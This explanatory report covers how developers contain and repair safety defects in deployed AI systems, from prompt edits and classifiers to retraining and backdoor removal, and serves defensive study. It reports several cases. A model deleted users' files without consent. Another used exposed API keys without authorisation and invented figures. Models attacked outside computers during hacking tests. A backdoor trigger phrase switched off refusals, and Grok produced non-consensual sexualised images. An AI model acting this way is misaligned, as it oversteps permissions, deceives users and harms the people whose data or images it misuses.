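# Fixing known safety defects in AI systems after deployment

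## What a known safety defect is and where it can be fixed

AI developers often discover faults in a model only after releasing it. Deployment means opening a model to real use, usually through a chat application or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A known safety defect is a repeatable harmful behaviour of a deployed system, or a gap in its safeguards, that someone at the developer has recorded or heard about from outside. Remediation is everything the developer then does about the defect, from first containing it to making a lasting repair and checking that the repair worked.

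A defect is known once one employee has noted it or one user has complained about it, whether or not anyone has acted on it. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a July 2026 entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, records that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole working databases without their consent. OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. The entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence of how many people lost data or how specific the warnings were.

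### Why a model has no faulty line

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's text to produce a reply. The weights are set by training, which repeats the same cycle an enormous number of times. The model produces text, a scoring procedure measures how far the text falls short of what the developer wanted, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting behaviour, and they generally cannot identify which weights produce a particular behaviour.

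Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for organisations that run AI products, contrasts these products with ordinary software. In ordinary software, the same input produces the same output, engineers trace a failure to a line of code, and they confirm the patch by replaying the failure. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a safe answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. The harmful answer can also result from a combination of the training data, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), documents the system looked up, and the user's phrasing. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow these factors down without isolating a single defect.

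It is useful to think of a known safety defect as a rate. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 50,000. At five million conversations a day, it gives about a hundred dangerous answers daily. A tester who tries 1,000 typical conversations has only about a 2% chance of seeing at least one (1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^1,000). The developer can therefore test in good faith, find nothing, and receive complaints the same week.

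Average failure rates are also misleading when someone is trying to get the bad answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, which is a simplification, each would have succeeded only about 7% of the time.

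### The places where a developer can intervene

A deployed system contains a good deal besides the model, and most of it is easier to change than the weights.

| Place | What the developer changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers themselves, through further training or direct editing | Copies of the old weights in other people's hands |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that precede every conversation | The model's underlying tendency |
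| Classifiers | A separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them | The main model, which may still produce the bad output behind the filter |
| Tools and permissions | What the model can do, such as browse, send, buy or delete | What the model writes |
| Product features | Memory, file uploads, usage limits or a whole function | The same model in other products |
| Withdrawal | Whether users can reach the model at all; a rollback returns them to an earlier version | Any defect that the earlier version shares |

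Only the first row describes weight-level repairs. The other rows describe system-level fixes. These include a rollback, which replaces one finished set of weights with another without correcting either.

An invented case shows how fixes in different places can be combined. A company runs a household assistant that reminds people to take their medicines and can reorder them from a pharmacy. A nurse reports that the assistant sometimes advises users who ask about a missed pill to take two at once. Within the hour, the company removes the assistant's permission to place pharmacy orders. By evening, its engineers have added an instruction to the system prompt that sends every question about missed doses to a pharmacist. The bad advice becomes rarer but returns in long conversations. The engineers add a classifier that blocks replies containing dosing advice. It works well in English but misses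 some replies in Portuguese, so the company switches off the medicine feature for Portuguese speakers. Meanwhile, a training team spends three weeks retraining the model on corrected conversations. When the same advice appears in ordinary chat, outside the medicine feature, the company checks the previous version of the model for the same fault, then returns users to that version until the retrained model is ready.

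*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains an early catalogue of such measures. It also includes restrictions on users: a developer can block particular people, limit access to a pre-approved list, cap the number of prompts per hour or ban high-stakes uses. The catalogue lists retraining to remove a dangerous capability alongside output filters, with the caveat that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, steers the model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the capability to produce them. This caveat matters for weight-level repairs generally.

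Withdrawing a model is the most drastic measure, and it gets harder with time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that many applications rely on, and whose sudden withdrawal may itself hurt people.

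### How a developer learns of a defect

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules for advanced AI, lists the main ways a developer can learn of a defect: automated monitoring, employees, users' complaints, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. O'Brien and colleagues add two ways to search for defects deliberately. A developer can keep testing a model for dangerous capabilities after release, and it can let outside researchers probe the model and report what they find.

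Each of these channels misses different defects. Monitoring covers the most conversations, but according to Microsoft, standard security tools do not detect odd output patterns or a change in behaviour after an update, and privacy settings that limit logging leave investigators with less evidence. A gap in a classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. Complaints depend on users noticing that something is wrong, so they are a poor way to detect flattery or plausible falsehoods.

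Employees see problems that never reach a user, and until recently these were handled largely informally. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (misalignment is behaviour at odds with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints). Any employee can now flag a case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, and investigators put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve; complex cases have no fixed timetable. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one of the first six cases, in which a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys (passwords that programs use), used them without authorisation, and made the figures up when it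 still could not find them.

The deadlines are for publishing, and OpenAI may publish before it has solved the problem. They still fill a gap in the existing rules. Earlier in September, OpenAI had confirmed its role in an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the European code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki incident did not fit cleanly into either category. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident weeks earlier.

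### Reports from outside researchers

Software companies have handled security reports from outsiders for three decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a security flaw tells the vendor first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a similar process for machine-learning models that would cover more than security. *Building Trust* (2024) assigned the first duty to the model's provider, who should publish a disclosure policy and sort incoming reports. Before any repair, someone has to check whether the reported flaw applies to the model's intended use, whether it can be reproduced, and how much harm it does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposed adding disclosure centres that would route reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports tagged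 "Llama 3.3". It also called for safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for people who test in good faith.

The most developed working scheme is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form that opened to the public in July 2026. In preparing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems differed widely. One form had 53 fields and another had seven, and only three of the twelve systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its exact version, how the user reached it (website, API or another company's product) and the user's location, which determines the applicable law. Most forms collected little beyond the model's name in a usable format.

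FLARE-AI follows Longpre's 2025 work in not restricting what counts as a flaw. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could exploit the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the reporter completes six required fields and can send the report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. Sending it to several developers matters because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, and the researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

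It is not yet known whether any of this speeds up repairs. The scheme is voluntary, and Longpre and colleagues list effects on reporting rates and on the handling of reports as topics for future research. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* mentions, in its account of the launch, a United States bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for flaw reports and keep a central database.

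What developers are expected to do about a reported flaw depends largely on the kind of flaw. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, last updated in August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Security vulnerabilities are reproducible, dangerous in the near term and open to a specific technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about these first and waits up to 60 days before publishing, or longer by agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix them. It handles behavioural flaws case by case. These include manipulation, deception and sycophancy, the excessive agreeableness that led OpenAI to roll back an update of its GPT-4o model in 2025. Transluce considers, among other things, whether a feasible fix exists or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, and whether publicity would help consumers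 choose a safer product. It may also withhold some of its test inputs so that it can later check whether the developer has fixed the broader problem or only the examples it was given.

Developers' obligations under these schemes are mostly procedural. They must receive the report, assess it, reply, and accept that it will probably become public. The prospect of publication pressures them to fix the defect. This pressure is weakest for behavioural flaws, which have no standard period before publication and may not have a fix yet.

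### From a report to a repair

*Deployment corrections* also offered one of the first full procedures for what happens inside the company, borrowed from cybersecurity. It has four stages.

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets the triggers for action and writes down who may decide. It agrees on fallbacks with customers for whom an outage would be dangerous. The authors suggest looking at Toyota's Andon cord, with which any worker on the line can stop production.
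2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect data on the deployed model and sort alerts into real incidents, harmless known activity such as approved tests, and false alarms.
3. **Execution.** The developer alerts authorities and affected companies, judges the severity, contains the harm and then repairs the cause.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer tests the repaired model before restoring service, ideally with outside help. It informs customers and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

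The third stage depends on the distinction between containment and remediation, which recurs throughout the subject. If a user is designing a pathogen with a model's help, closing the account is containment. O'Brien and colleagues use "remediation" to mean changing the model so that it no longer helps the next such user, which is narrower than the definition above. If the design has already circulated, containment of that incident has failed, but the model is still worth fixing.

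The paper illustrates its procedure with hypothetical cases, so it provides no evidence that the procedure works. It also concedes that a company that withdraws a model bears the cost alone and may lose customers to a less careful rival.

Much of this sequence now appears in developers' own documents. Under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff rate an incident's severity, investigate its cause and scope, contain it, and then put longer-term solutions in place. They hold a retrospective only "if needed". The public description commits the company to legal deadlines for reporting but sets no time limit for the longer-term solutions. Microsoft recommends blocking known bad inputs or restricting access within the first hour, extending the block to related variants within 24 hours, and fixing the source over the following days or weeks. It also recommends monitoring the system after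 each step, because a single clean test proves little when outputs vary. Both documents describe what a company should do and don't record how quickly defects were actually repaired.

### Why released weights cannot be recalled

These procedures require the developer to control access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights, which anyone can then download and run. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

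Whoever runs a downloaded copy controls its system prompt, classifiers and tools, and can leave the safeguards out. Taking down the original download page doesn't remove copies on other machines. The developer can release corrected weights, but each user decides whether to switch, and a person who wants the harmful behaviour has good reason to keep the old version. Fine-tuning can also undo a successful repair to the weights, with little expertise or expense. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of variants with the guardrails deliberately removed.

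The problem matters more because open models trail the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate in late 2025. It also affects how much a responsible outsider should disclose about a flaw they discover. Transluce reserves the right to withhold dangerous details when a flaw is in an open-weight model that nobody can feasibly patch, because publication would then mainly help attackers.

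## Fixes that leave the weights unchanged

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often deploy a system-level fix within hours, but the fix affects only requests that pass through it. Users of a different app, business customers with their own system prompts and the developer's own researchers may all reach the same weights by a route the fix doesn't cover.

### Editing the system prompt

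An engineer can rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions, and new conversations then begin with the new text. The edit takes minutes, and so does restoring the old wording. xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok this way in July 2025.

Users lose useful help when an instruction is worded too broadly. An instruction never to discuss doses would stop the household assistant described earlier from giving bad advice about missed pills, but also from reading a label aloud to someone who can't see it. The model may also not follow the instruction, because it receives instructions as more text to take into account, and a long conversation or an insistent user can outweigh them.

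OpenAI has reported that changing the instructions and software around a model can greatly reduce unsafe behavior. In July 2026, its models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. For its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises computers outside its assigned task while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. It compared the short, generic system prompts it gives research models with the system prompt and harness of Codex, its coding product. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. With the Codex prompt and harness, the tendency to compromise outside systems could drop to less than 1% of its level with the generic prompts.

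OpenAI made this measurement itself and called the experiments preliminary. Its account omits the starting rate and the number of runs, and "can drop" does not describe a typical result. The prompt and the harness changed together, so nobody outside the company can tell which of them caused the reduction. The product is also uncertain, because CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story on the report, quotes a version of the sentence that credits the ChatGPT harness instead of the Codex one. The starting rate matters because it determines how many attacks remain. If a model attacked outside systems in one run out of five, a 100-fold reduction would leave one run in 500, which is still a lot of attacks for a company that runs thousands of agents.

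### A learned prefix

Written instructions did much less in experiments on smaller, open models. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) found that the instruction "Generate safe responses" barely reduced toxic output. They proposed replacing the written instruction with numbers that training can adjust.

A language model starts by converting each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, each list has 4,096 entries. The patch consists of 50 additional lists, which the system inserts before the user's text. These lists don't correspond to any words, so a person could not type them. The patch has 204,800 adjustable numbers (50 × 4,096), about 0.003% of the model's total, and the original weights don't change.

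The training needs a second model that already behaves more safely. Ideally, one would choose the patch P that minimises the average, over many prompts x, of

KL( π_safe(· | x) ‖ π_old(· | [P; x]) )

Here π_safe and π_old are the probabilities that the safer and the older model assign to each possible next token, [P; x] is the prompt with the patch in front of it, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A company that can reach the safer model only through an API often cannot see those probabilities. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate the goal in two stages, using only the safer model's written answers:

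1. **Imitation.** The safer model answers a set of prompts. Training adjusts the patch until the old model, with the patch in place, tends to reproduce those answers token by token.
2. **Preference.** Each prompt now comes with two answers, a preferred one from the safer model and a rejected one from the unpatched old model. Training minimises −log σ(βr), where r measures how much the patch has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer compared with that of the rejected one. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how strongly the preference counts.

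Pairs are discarded if the two answers are about equally safe or if the "safe" answer is itself harmful. Imitation alone kept the text fluent but made it only slightly safer, while preference training alone made it safer but less fluent.

The researchers tested the patch on three problems: toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. The models came from the Llama, Aya, Vicuna, Gemma and Mistral families and had between 7 and 13 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The patch reduced toxicity in Llama-2-7B by 69% after 1.7 hours of training. LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices inside the model, reduced it by 73% with about 200 times as many adjustable numbers. The patch slowed the model by 2.5%, compared with 24% for LoRA, although engineers can avoid most of LoRA's delay by merging its matrices into the weights.

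The researchers sent each model 320 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the patched models gave unsafe answers about as rarely as the safer models they imitated. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because the researchers used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to pick the training pairs and judge the final answers. Training may therefore have taught the models to give answers that this particular classifier rates as safe.

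A vendor usually has more than one defect to fix, but combining patches worked poorly. Arif and colleagues tried several ways of handling toxicity and gender bias together in Llama-2-7B. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Patch | Toxic rate | Explicit gender-bias score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 0.70 |
| Average of a toxicity patch and a bias patch | 100% | 0.60 |
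| Bias patch trained on top of the toxicity patch | 83% | 0.15 |
| One patch trained on toxicity, then on a mixture of both | 58% | 0.03 |

Averaging the patches eliminated the improvement in toxicity. The best compromise preserved only part of it and required retraining the patch. A vendor therefore could not issue a separate patch for each defect, as software companies do. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the updates as composable.

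The patch's more basic limitation is that it requires a safer reference model. It therefore suits a company that has already repaired its newest model and wants to protect customers who still run the old one, but it doesn't help with a defect that every available model shares. A customer who runs the model locally can also leave the patch out.

### Adding a classifier

A developer that already runs a classifier can fairly quickly add a category or lower the threshold for blocking. A new classifier needs examples, training and testing before it can be used.

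The main drawback for users is false alarms, which are hard to avoid when a defect is rare. The model in the earlier example gives about 100 dangerous answers in five million conversations a day. If a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will stop 95 dangerous answers and about 5,000 harmless ones. Roughly 98% of the answers it blocks will therefore be harmless. The developer can raise the threshold to block fewer harmless answers, but then more dangerous ones get through. Every check also takes computing time, and a classifier that has to read a complete answer delays the reply.

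Classifiers miss what their training examples didn't cover, such as an unfamiliar language, a coded phrase or a harmful task split into innocent-looking steps. They also give no protection when they are switched off. To measure the models' capabilities, OpenAI ran them in ExploitGym without its production classifiers, which would have flagged the high-risk output, according to the August report.

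OpenAI uses a related check for actions in Codex's "auto-review" mode. A second model examines any command that needs elevated permissions before the harness runs it, then blocks the command or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI applied the reviewer to records of the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This was another preliminary experiment, and replaying old records cannot show what the models would have tried after the reviewer blocked them. The check also interrupts the user's work. OpenAI recommends the mode to customers but doesn't say it is mandatory.

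### Restricting tools and features

Engineers can usually remove a tool, disable a feature or limit who may use it through existing account settings and permissions. These changes also affect legitimate users. For example, switching off photo editing to stop sexual deepfakes also stops people from removing a stranger from a holiday picture.

Removing a tool is more dependable than asking the model not to use it, because no prompt can give the model a permission it lacks. Removal works only if the model has no other way to do the same thing. Restricting users is weaker still. It may reduce the number of harmful requests, but the model remains just as likely to comply with the rest, and users can evade a location-based block by connecting through another country.

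### Rollback and suspension

A developer can roll back to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. This is quick if the earlier version is still running on the developer's servers and slower if engineers have to reinstall it. The old version has a considerable advantage over a newly repaired model because the developer already knows how it behaves in real use.

When a developer rolls back to an earlier version, users lose whatever the newer one did better, including any other safety improvements from the same update. Businesses that adjusted their software to the newer version have to adjust it again. A rollback fails if the old version has the same defect or if the cause lies elsewhere, for example in a new tool. A newly launched product has no earlier version to return to.

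Suspension is the temporary withdrawal of a model or one of its functions. It is the only one of these measures that stops harm through a service without anyone understanding the defect, provided it covers every entry point. Its cost gives the developer a strong incentive to end it early. Suspension does not change the model, so the defect will still be there when the service resumes unless someone has repaired it in the meantime.

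Governments can also impose a suspension. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it’s illegal* reported that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026 after people had used its image generator to undress real women and children in images.

### What happened when xAI restricted Grok's image editing

The Grok affair shows how product-level restrictions perform when many people try to get around them. In late December 2025, Musk's social network X introduced a feature for editing any image on the platform, including those posted by other people. Users soon found prompts that produced sexualised pictures of identifiable people. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that Grok was at one point generating more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

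Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place* lists three ways people could reach the image generator: the @Grok account, which replies to posts on X; the Grok chatbot inside X; and a standalone Grok service. The restrictions were not the same for all three.

On 9 January, X limited image editing to paying users. Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still undress people in pictures and that the web version of Grok still did so for free. On 14 January, X announced that the @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into bikinis and similar clothing for any user, including subscribers. Channels Television's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that X also promised to block users from generating such pictures wherever they were illegal. The company mentioned only "technological measures", so outsiders cannot rule out that xAI also retrained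 the model.

Reporters began testing the new rules immediately. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* summarises the results of a journalist at The Verge, who uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so in its app, in the chatbot on X and on its website, where he did not need an account.

In a larger test, nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to make the pictures sexually provocative or humiliating. They often added that the person had not consented or was a victim of abuse. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The drop could be chance in samples this small, and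 Reuters could not determine the cause. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests every time.

Reuters also found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images. This was an important effect of the restrictions, because Grok had posted those images where all of X could see them, often in reply to the victim. The restrictions did much less to stop people from making such images with the chatbot in private. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X's announcement, while Reuters was still obtaining the pictures that the new rules were meant to prevent.

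Social Media Today reported that the problem was still present in June, when WIRED examined hundreds of public links to images made with Grok and found that dozens led to sexualised pictures or videos, some made without the subject's consent. xAI took down the links that WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Removing the links dealt with existing outputs but did not show that Grok would refuse similar requests.

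Dufresne concluded in the same month that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law. He asked them to suspend the image generator, Grok Imagine, until they could show that its safeguards worked. xAI refused but agreed to search for sexual deepfakes proactively and to provide quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem was solved. These changes encouraged Dufresne, according to News' *Groks AI image generation tool violated Canadian privacy law* (2026), but he had no power to fine the company or order it to do more. X disputes his findings and maintains that it took all reasonable steps. The case remains open because the company has not shown that the safeguards work.

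Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, announced on 14 October 2026 that it had gathered its evidence on X and would now decide whether the company had complied with the law. Ofcom cannot investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has nevertheless added restrictions there after talks with Ofcom. One prevents people with British internet addresses from using the service's image generator to view, generate or share pornographic content. This is another restriction by location, so the service is unchanged for users elsewhere.

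The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not announced an outcome by early December. Vergnolle (2026), writing then in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, called the case a test of whether Europe enforces its existing laws. She argues that Grok lacked safeguards because the company had chosen to remove them or not to build them. An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission is taking comments on how to apply the ban until 8 January 2027.

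### Whether a system-level fix is enough

People who favour these fixes can argue that they are fast and reversible. If a new instruction makes the model refuse reasonable questions, an engineer can delete it the same afternoon, whereas a round of training may cause new faults that take weeks to find. They can also argue that a defect matters only where it can hurt someone. A company that serves a model through one well-guarded product may never need to change the weights if the remaining failures are rare and not catastrophic. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction supports this argument if independent tests confirm it, and so does the improvement in Grok's public account.

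Critics reply that the underlying tendency remains and will reappear wherever the model runs without its protections. OpenAI's evidence also supports the critics. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the production prompts, classifiers and auto-review, and the company's comparison suggests that those protections had been preventing much of this behavior. Models run without them every time researchers test their full abilities, though a developer may regard such use as exceptional.

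The Grok case is less clear-cut because editing clothes in a photograph is a legitimate ability that a fashion retailer might want, and the harm comes from using it on someone who has not consented. An image generator usually cannot check consent, so some of the protection has to come from rules about accounts, uploads and sharing. But the Reuters reporters explicitly told Grok that the subjects had not consented, and it made the pictures anyway. The rival systems refused, which shows that refusal was technically possible, but not whether it came from their training or their filters.

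The critics have the better case for models that act on their own, because the developer regularly runs them without the full set of protections. A system-level fix may be enough for an ordinary chatbot with a narrow fault, as long as the developer tests every entry point and keeps checking after the first complaints stop. OpenAI's plan of action after the Hugging Face incident goes beyond its production safeguards to include tighter network controls and broader monitoring, as well as new training aimed at each kind of misbehaviour it had found.

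## Repairs made by retraining or editing the weights

A weight-level repair changes the model itself, so it applies wherever the developer runs the new weights, including on test machines that have no filters. It is slower and less predictable than a system-level fix because engineers usually have to change the training and then check how the model behaves.

### The steps of a repair

The company in the earlier example spent three weeks retraining its household assistant to stop telling people to take two pills at once. The table shows how long each of the usual steps took. Both the example and the figures are invented.

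| Step | What the team does | People | Computing power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the defect | Gets the same version of the model to give the bad advice again | One engineer | Very little | 1 day |
| Build a measure | Writes 600 questions about missed doses, in two languages, and a rule for grading the answers | Three pharmacists, one engineer | Little | 5 days |
| Find a likely cause | Trains small test models with and without the suspect data | Two researchers | Several short training runs | 4 days |
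| Prepare the correction | Writes better example answers or changes what training rewards | Two researchers, three pharmacists | Moderate, since a model drafts the examples | 3 days |
| Train | Adjusts the weights of the full model | One engineer | The largest single run | 1 day |
| Test for regressions | Checks other subjects, languages and known defects | Two testers | Moderate | 3 days |
| Release | Gives the new model to a few users, then to everyone | One engineer, support staff | Same as normal service | 4 days |

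Reproducing a rare defect can take much longer than a day. If a bad answer appears once in 50,000 conversations, the team needs about 150,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Engineers therefore tend to start from the conversation in the complaint and vary it. Anthropic did something similar after its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers during a hacking exercise. Its researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the record, edited the evidence it was given and checked whether its actions changed.

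The measure can require a lot of expert time and may not be ready when a developer needs it. OpenAI was still working on better benchmarks (standard tests) for conversations about emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

Researchers often look for the cause of a defect by ablation, which means leaving one ingredient out of the training and checking whether the defect goes away. Each ablation requires another training run, and the search may not find the cause.

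The correction also takes many attempts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automated searches for repairs that allowed about 30 minutes per attempt on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. A search made roughly 150 attempts, which took some 75 hours of computing for models with only 2 to 7 billion weights. A leading model needs far more computing for each attempt.

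### Four ways to change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The team collects prompts with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. The team can compare many sets of examples quickly, which is why Anthropic's researchers used this method for most of their experiments on blackmail, described below. However, the model may learn the right answer for the situations in the examples and little else.

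Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. A task, its tools and its scoring rule make up an environment. A team can correct a rule that rewards bad behaviour, remove the environment, or add environments that reward good behaviour. Anthropic, for example, took tasks designed to build skills, made them impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Reinforcement learning suits defects that develop over many actions. It usually needs more computing power than fine-tuning because the model has to work through whole tasks. A careless scoring rule can also introduce new reward hacking.

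A developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and repeat the rest of the training with different data or rewards. Unlike a rollback, this produces a new model. It helps if the defect developed late in training. The developer has to pay again for all the training after the checkpoint, and the new model may also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the defect.

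Direct editing skips most of this. ROME, a well-known method, calculates a small change to one layer of a model so that it associates, say, the Eiffel Tower with a different city. The edit is fast, but refusing dangerous requests is a much broader behaviour than recalling one fact, so editing may work better as a supplement to retraining. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the automated researchers combined safety training with an edit to an internal pattern that controls refusal, to defend against jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals). Researchers are also trying to make models easier to edit from the start. A method described on Anthropic's alignment blog confines dangerous knowledge to part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part later. This doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

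### When the reported prompt is only a symptom

A complaint usually contains one conversation, but correcting only that conversation can fail badly. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) examines one such case, in which an attacker slips examples into a company's fine-tuning data. The model then behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase, called a trigger, which switches off its refusals. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

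In most of the experiments, the phrase that triggered harmful answers was "Current year: 2026". Suppose a user includes it in a request for advice on hunting endangered jaguars and avoiding wildlife patrols, gets full instructions, and reports the response to the company. The company then trains the model to refuse the jaguar question. This appears to resolve the complaint, but the model still complies with other harmful requests that include the phrase.

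Patcher is a repair method for a developer that has the weights and one bad conversation but doesn't know whether a trigger exists. It first looks for the words that caused the answer. If x is the prompt and r₁, r₂, … are the tokens of the bad answer, the method calculates

L = −Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | x, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

L is small when the model considers the bad answer likely. Each token i in the prompt has an embedding eᵢ, and its score is

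Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

If a token has a high score, a small change to it would greatly change the probability of the bad answer. A clustering algorithm splits the scores into a high group and a low group, and Patcher treats the tokens in the high group as the trigger.

In the second stage, Patcher inserts the suspected trigger into 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them with and without the trigger. The training also penalises changes to the model's behaviour on 150 harmless requests and on the harmful requests without the trigger, using the same KL measure as the learned prefix described earlier.

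Gao and colleagues compared Patcher with ten other methods. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B after one type of attack. The ordinary task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

| Repair | Harmful requests with the trigger that succeeded | Accuracy on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 93% |
| Removing some weights, then fine-tuning | 96% | 92% |
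| Direct editing with MEND | 96% | 93% |
| Direct editing with ROME | 92% | 93% |
| Mudjacking, an earlier patching method | 34% | 92% |
| Patcher | 0% | 93% |

The researchers also ran Patcher without the examples that contained the trigger. This version trained the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests, and the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. The model already refused such requests, so the training taught it almost nothing about the trigger.

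The comparison puts ROME and MEND at a disadvantage because they were built to correct facts. The attack was also severe, with poisoned examples making up half of the fine-tuning data by default, although Patcher also worked at proportions from 5% to 60%. A more important limitation is that Patcher works only if the reported prompt contains the trigger. When an attacker planted two kinds of trigger, one round of repair could miss one of them, and the researchers then had to run the method again.

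Most known defects don't come from an attacker and aren't triggered by a single phrase, but a repair can still correct one case and leave related ones unfixed. The household assistant might learn to answer the nurse's question about a missed blood-pressure pill correctly and still recommend double doses of antibiotics.

### OpenAI's update for users in distress

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, which it had trained to recognise distress better, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional help. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) attributes the improvement to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from 60 countries took part in the evaluations.

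OpenAI had announced the wider programme a month earlier, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It gave itself 120 days for the work and said that some of it was already under way, so the repair took longer than the month between the two dates. The programme also included a system-level fix that would send sensitive ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

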